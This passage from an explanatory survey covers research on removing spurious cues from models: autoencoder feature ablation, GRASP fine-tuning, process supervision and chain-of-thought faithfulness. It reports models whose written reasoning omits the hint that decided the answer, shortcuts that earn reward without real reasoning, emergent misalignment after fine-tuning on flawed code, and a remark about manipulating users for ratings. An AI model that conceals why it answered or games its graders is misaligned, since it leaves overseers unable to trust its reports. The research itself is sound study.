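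A cue can also be spread over more features than anyone switches off. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, used an automated version of the biography test with a single layer of Pythia-70M and the 20 features most closely tied to gender. They measured how much of the possible improvement the correction achieved:

```
score = (accuracy after − accuracy before)
        / (accuracy with balanced labels − accuracy before)
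```

For professors and nurses, Gadgil and colleagues' best result was 0.066, or less than 7% of the possible improvement. The original test, with 55 features from many parts of the model, scores about 0.86 by the same formula. When they combined eight autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, the score was 0.021. They suggest that the combination contained more than 20 similar gender features, so the ones left on still revealed the person's gender.

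### A language model as the judge

A person can read 67 features, but larger models and longer lists soon make this impractical. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the person with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, they gave Claude the five passages that activated it most and the five words it promoted most. Claude then scored the feature's connection to each concept from 0 to 4.

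Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the instructions until the model's ratings agreed reasonably well with theirs. Agreement reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model tended to miss connections, giving a rating of 0 to features that were related to the concept. Their version of SHIFT switches off features that seem unrelated to the profession, so a missed connection can remove valid evidence. They wanted a quick way to compare autoencoders, and imperfect ratings may be good enough for that.

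*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies a similar procedure to CLIP, a vision-language model, but takes the components directly from CLIP's weights instead of training an autoencoder. The researchers considered it impractical to inspect all 4,096 components in the last four layers by hand, so they had GPT-5-mini rate how closely each component's description related to backgrounds or locations, from 1 to 5. They then switched off every component rated 3 or higher to make CLIP less dependent on the background when classifying birds.

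In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (August 2026), Mu and Chen trained models to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days. The dataset had 49,832 notes, about 1,830 for patients who died. A model can rely on formatting, such as a template or a row of separators, that happens to correlate with the outcome at one hospital. The researchers trained autoencoders on clinical notes and had a small Gemini model describe each feature from the ten passages that activated it most strongly. They used a stricter rule for blocking features, requiring three separate runs to all classify a feature as unrelated to mortality and as an artefact, meaning a trace of formatting or of the removal of personal details.

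To block a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the model's activity and left everything else unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. This preserves clinical information that has no feature of its own, but also any artefact without one. They then trained the model's later layers with the artefact features blocked.

The table shows the AUC for two medical language models, with the autoencoder at two layers. It covers one of the types of autoencoder the researchers tried. For comparison, they also deleted the identified artefacts from the text of the notes.

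| Model and layer | Ordinary training | Artefacts deleted from text | Artefact features blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |

Blocking features worked better than deleting text in all four comparisons, though only narrowly in the first, and better than ordinary training in three. With another type of autoencoder, ClinicalBERT still improved, but Clinical-Longformer did slightly worse at both layers than with ordinary training.

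Mu and Chen also tested whether the choice of blocked features mattered. In ClinicalBERT, blocking artefact features improved the predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse. The language model's judgements therefore contained useful information. But no clinician checked those judgements, and some artefacts may carry real information about patients. All the notes came from one institution, so the study could not show whether the corrected models work better at another hospital with different artefacts.

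The same features also explain each patient's prediction. For every feature, the researchers estimated how much the prediction would change without it. On 30 test notes, the estimated order of importance closely matched the order they found by removing each feature, with a rank correlation of 0.976. In one model, signs of palliative care and acute kidney failure raised the predicted risk, and being able to walk independently lowered it. These explanations are useful to a doctor only if the descriptions of the features are right.

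### Features on unfamiliar data

A person who rejects a feature assumes that it will mean the same thing on new inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that this assumption is often wrong. They cite a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

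In their hypothetical example, the doctors in a translation model's training data are all men, and no other men appear. A neuron that responds to doctors and a neuron that responds to men would be active on exactly the same sentences, so nobody could tell from these data which one they had found. The judges in the biography test avoided this problem by reading general text. An autoencoder trained only on the biased biographies might have combined gender and profession in a single feature, and then nobody could have rejected one without the other.

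Corrections have to work on new combinations of concepts, such as a male nurse when all the nurses in the training data were women. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a small artificial example in which an autoencoder's training data paired concept A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The autoencoder failed to reconstruct the missing pair, even when the researchers supplied the true concepts during training.

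Features can also leave out information that the model could easily use. In a test on photographs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier trained on the original activity reached an F1 score of about 0.998, while the best combination of autoencoder features reached 0.897. The classifier had the advantage of more help from labels, but the gap is large. A model might therefore rely on a cue that is hard to find in the list of features a person reviews.

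Different autoencoders can also give her different lists. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two training runs on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. This may be less serious than it sounds because, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions, and the others have little effect individually. But many of the unstable features respond to rare surface patterns in the text, which could include a hospital's formatting quirks. The unstable features fall within groups of directions that reappear in each run, so rejecting a whole group might be safer than rejecting a single feature.

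Further training can make a judgement about a feature out of date, as Fel and colleagues found when their network began to represent the background in a new direction. SHIFT avoids this in the biography test because only the final linear classifier changes. Mu and Chen similarly kept every layer up to the autoencoder fixed.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

A language model can pick up a spurious cue during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset. Developers can block the cue while the model learns instead of switching it off afterwards. Casademunt and colleagues did this in 2025 by removing the directions of unwanted concepts from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. Mu and Chen describe the aim as suppressing unintended generalisations such as gender bias.

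Emergent misalignment is one reason to want this. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the dataset presented the same code as teaching material. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains the result as a spurious correlation. Every training example combined the task of writing flawed code with the character of someone hiding malicious intent, and the model learned both.

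They raise two objections to removing concepts from the model's activity. First, someone has to identify the concept beforehand, and hardly anyone would have thought to look for a malicious character before the effect was discovered. Second, removing a concept altogether can damage the model if the concept also has a proper use. For instance, a coding assistant may need to represent malicious intent to recognise an attack.

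The second objection doesn't always apply. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected features in Gemma-2-9B and reduced its race and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising demographic groups from names. Selecting features with a strong effect on the output worked for stereotypes about professions, but selecting features that merely correlated with the demographic group worked better for bias about education.

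Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a method, GRASP, that leaves the concept in place and only stops fine-tuning from making the model rely on it more. They fine-tune the model once in the usual way and find the strongest single pattern in how each weight matrix changed. Then they discard the result, start again from the original model and remove that pattern from every update:

```
g ← g − ⟨g, u·vᵀ⟩ · u·vᵀ
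```

Here g is the gradient for one weight matrix, and u and v are the output and input directions of the pattern. The angle brackets measure how much of the pattern the gradient contains.

GRASP removed all the misalignment caused by the flawed code in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. It also more than halved the political drift of a model trained on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users.

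The method doesn't require anyone to label the cue, but it assumes that the cue changes the weights more strongly than any single part of the task does. This is plausible for a malicious character that appears in every example, since earlier safety training had suppressed such behaviour, but less so for a subtle cue in a simple task, where the strongest pattern could be the task itself. The mathematical guarantee doesn't hold in that case, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the subject inspect the pattern and decide whether to remove it.

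## Feedback on the written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought reasoning, before they answer. This text can serve as an explanation without a heat map or a dictionary of features. An annotator reads it and rejects any step she thinks is wrong.

### Labels for answers and labels for steps

Outcome supervision trains a model on whether its final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on judgements of each step of its reasoning. Suppose a model is asked how many pens a school has left after buying 5 boxes of 12 and giving away 20. The right answer is 40, and the model writes the following solution.

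| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| To find the number of pens, multiply 5 by 12. | correct | correct |
| 5 × 12 = 50 | correct | incorrect |
| 50 − 20 = 40 | correct | incorrect |
| The answer is 40. | correct | incorrect |

The multiplication gives a total that is 10 too low and the subtraction gives a remainder that is 10 too high, so the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. Outcome supervision therefore rewards the whole solution, even though such errors would rarely cancel in another problem.

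The process labels follow the scheme that Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, and that step and every later one counted as incorrect. A step was a major mistake if it contained false information or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution.

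The researchers wanted to know how often a model reaches the right answer through flawed steps. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One version of the model learned to imitate human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because the model learns from every step. Another version started with only five worked examples. It generated 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the process.

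At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model, a second network that scores solutions. They trained one kind of reward model on final answers and another on labels for individual steps. Human raters then looked for flawed steps in the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems per model. The table shows the results in percent.

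| Language model trained on | Solution selected by | Wrong final answers | Flawed steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

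With majority voting, the two versions gave almost the same number of wrong answers, but the version trained on final answers more often had flawed reasoning behind its correct answers. In one case it reached the correct number after writing that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The rate of flawed reasoning was 7.9% for this version and 4.8% for the other when a flaw counted only if both raters saw it, and 31.7% and 18.0% when one rater was enough.

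The step labels added little to what the outcome reward model could do. Its judgements matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for the network than working out the answer. They warned that this might not hold in other fields, where wrong steps can be more useful for getting a good result. For instance, a model may earn higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

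Lightman and colleagues applied process supervision to harder mathematics problems in 2023. They collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, compared with 9,856 in the 2022 training set. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems, and choosing which solutions to label made the annotators' work more effective. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that process supervision also produced better answers than outcome supervision in this case.

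### Replacing the human labels

Developers have since looked for cheaper labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several methods that estimate a step's quality from sampled continuations. The model completes the same partial solution several times, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer.

A reasoning step can be labelled without a human annotator by having the model continue from it several times and scoring the step by the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. A false step can still score well. If the model writes "5 × 12 = 50" but corrects the error and reaches the right answer in six of eight continuations, the step scores 0.75. The score is therefore closer to outcome supervision than to a person's judgement of the step.

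*LeanPRM* uses labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a grader for proofs written in ordinary language. A formal check can establish that a step is valid, but few subjects outside mathematics allow one. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), research on step graders still concentrates on formal reasoning. Its own grader assesses answers based on retrieved documents, and must judge both the logic of each step and whether the documents support it. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step grading to the protocols of biology experiments.

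Learned graders also make mistakes. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in the standard datasets, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a grader's scores can learn to exploit the grader's errors without reasoning any better. For tasks built from well-defined operations, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with a program that checks each step against a declared specification.

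### Correct steps that did not decide the answer

Even a perfect grader of steps would establish only that the written reasoning is correct. It could still be unfaithful.

A model's written reasoning is an output, like its answer, so training can change the reasoning while the same cue still decides the answer. Developers compute an attribution map, by contrast, from the model itself. Changing the map requires some change in how the model responds to its input, even if the new map looks right under only one explanation method.

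Suppose a model chooses option B because the prompt mentions a professor who favours B, but its written reasoning cites a formula. An annotator who rejects the formula may only teach the model to write a better derivation of B. She can't reject the professor's opinion as a reason, because the written reasoning never mentions it. Training that rewards or penalises the written reasoning can also make it less informative about how the model reached its answer.

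*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the written steps. Reasoning is unfaithful when a misleading hint changes the answer directly and leaves the steps almost the same. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) goes further and argues that written reasoning is only a verbal product that accompanies the computation, and was never the model's own reasoning.

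That seems too strong as a general claim. A model may need to write down intermediate results to solve a long problem, and Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cite evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model depends on it in this way. They also measured how much individual steps mattered. At each point in a solution, they had the model complete the text 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer:

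```
importance of a step = share reaching the same answer from just after the step
                       − share reaching the same answer from just before it
```

In one geometry solution, the model wrote two similar sentences questioning whether it had made an error. One had no effect on the answer, while the other led it to find a wrong sign and raised the share of correct answers from about 52% to 94%.

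The researchers then tested whether language models could pick out the important steps by reading the text. They scored these graders with a measure that combines how many important steps a grader finds with how many of its choices are right. Because of noise in the data, even a perfect grader would have scored only about 0.5 to 0.65. Graders trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with right ones. The low scores on right answers matter because explanation feedback is most needed when the answer is right but the reason may be wrong. However, the main results come from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. A step can also be logically necessary yet have no measured importance if the model would almost certainly have written it anyway.

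Du and colleagues also gave a small reasoning model 100 moral questions with and without a hint about the answer. The hint raised the share of answers that agreed with it from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one step that clearly affected the answer fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. An annotator who corrected individual steps in the responses given with the hint would therefore usually have been correcting text that made little difference to the answer.

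### How often models state the cue

Researchers commonly test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question and looking for cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. They then count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, which Young summarises, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

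Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, with 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. The type of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning (%) |
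|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4 |

These figures don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39% in the older one and 74.8% in the newer one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same 10,276 cases another way raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6%.

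Which text the annotator reads also matters. In a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses, so an annotator who sees only the response would usually have no chance to object.

A model can mention a cue without saying that it acted on the cue. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models information about a person's preferences, such as political views, and then asked for an opinion on a related matter, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. They counted reasoning as faithful only if it stated the model's decision to tailor its answer to the preference.

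All 15 models stated this less often when the information came from a tool than when identical text appeared in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The models also stated this less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when a summary described it directly.

To find how often a model follows a cue without saying so, the researchers combined two rates:

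```
unstated use = share of answers that follow the cue
               × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)
```

If half of all answers follow the cue and the reasoning states the decision to follow it in 60% of those cases, unstated use is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers. On this measure too, all 15 models did worse with tools, by 3 to 21 points. Language models that act as agents get much of their information from tools, so their written reasoning may omit the cues an annotator most needs to see.

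The problem also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found contradictory reasoning on ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not fully. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which the reasoning left out important parts of a decision. In its tests, interpretability tools offered no improvement over the transcript alone, so looking inside the model is not yet an easy substitute.

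Training may make written reasoning more faithful. *CRoS* (2026) reports that a reward based on scrambled reasoning texts improved both accuracy and faithfulness. Its test added hints towards wrong answers to questions the model could otherwise answer correctly, which makes it easier to attribute a changed answer to the hint. A model that acknowledges a hint has still followed it, so someone still has to correct the model, but the acknowledgement gives an annotator something to reject.

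### Answer shortcuts learned from hints

Training a model on written reasoning can teach it shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies small models that learn from a larger model's written solutions. If a solution doesn't support its answer, the small model may learn to get the answer directly from the question without relying on the reasoning.

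Their remedy was to train the small model both to answer questions with sound reasoning and to rewrite unsound reasoning. They also gave more weight to examples in which the reasoning and answer were consistent. For one small model, average accuracy over five test sets was 52.9%, compared with 49.9% for the best earlier method. For another, it was 61.2%, slightly below the earlier method's 61.6%. No person judged the reasoning used for training. A solution counted as sound if the larger model's final answer was right, even if it contained two errors that cancelled out.

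In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately created answer shortcuts. In one experiment, they trained a model on mathematics problems in which the question's index number was also the answer. The model earned high rewards during training but failed when they removed the number or made it misleading. Its written solutions still looked like ordinary mathematics.

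To detect this, the researchers interrupted the reasoning after each step, forced the model to answer, and measured how strongly it favoured particular continuations:

```
confidence = Σ p · log p
```

Here p is the probability of each possible next piece of text. If the model gives one continuation a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the confidence is about −0.33, compared with −0.69 for an even split. Models that used a shortcut tended to be confident from the beginning, while models that reasoned faithfully became confident gradually. In the experiment with index numbers, the method ranked a shortcut solution above a faithful one about 87% of the time.

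A model may be confident early because it knows the answer, not because it has used a shortcut. When Du and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on mathematics problems without hints, 61% of its responses were on course for the right answer from the first step. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only difficult questions.

They also found that reward models were easily misled by shortcut solutions. Among the mathematics solutions that the reward models accepted, the share with right answers was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share with faithful reasoning. For code, the gap was 7.15 points. The researchers then used their confidence measure to flag suspicious solutions and added a sentence warning that the text probably did not match the model's decision process. With these warnings, the reward models accepted more faithful solutions, with no loss of accuracy.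 A plain warning worked better than one that stated a probability. The warnings corrected the reward models' preferences, but the researchers did not train a language model with the corrected reward models.

### Spurious reasons to call a tool

A language model that acts as an agent can also learn the wrong reason for an action. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter helps. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a tag that resembled a web index entry, to every factual question. Then they tested whether the cue would make the agent search the web during a mathematics problem.

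The table shows by how many percentage points the cue increased the search rate on two sets of mathematics problems. For comparison, an agent trained without cues increased its search rate by at most 1.8 points.

| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K | DeepMath, corrected | GSM8K, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction about the answer's format | 21.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Web index tag | 19.9 | 39.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
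| Reference tag | 7.7 | 20.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Outcome supervision can miss unnecessary searches, because an agent can ignore a useless result and still answer correctly. On GSM8K, the web index tag raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%, but accuracy was 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it.

The shortcut appeared only for a tool the agent had learned to use well. During training, the agent became more accurate on factual questions but hardly improved at mathematics, and cues that suggested Python did not lead to a comparable rise in needless Python calls. The cue also had to be reliable. The format instruction had a strong effect when at least 80% of the training examples containing it were factual questions, but almost no effect at 70%. Yang and colleagues trained each version only once, so these limits are approximate.

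To correct the agent, a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether the question required each tool call. A right answer earned 1 point, and each unnecessary call subtracted 0.5. This check did not require identifying the spurious cue. The agent almost stopped making needless searches, and its accuracy on problems with the cue rose in all six comparisons, by 1.8 to 10.2 percentage points.

This feedback avoids part of the problem with written reasoning, because a tool call is an observable action. The agent cannot avoid the penalty by explaining its search better. But the judge may be wrong about what a question requires. The tests also used only mathematics problems, so they don't show whether the penalty also discourages searches that the agent needs.
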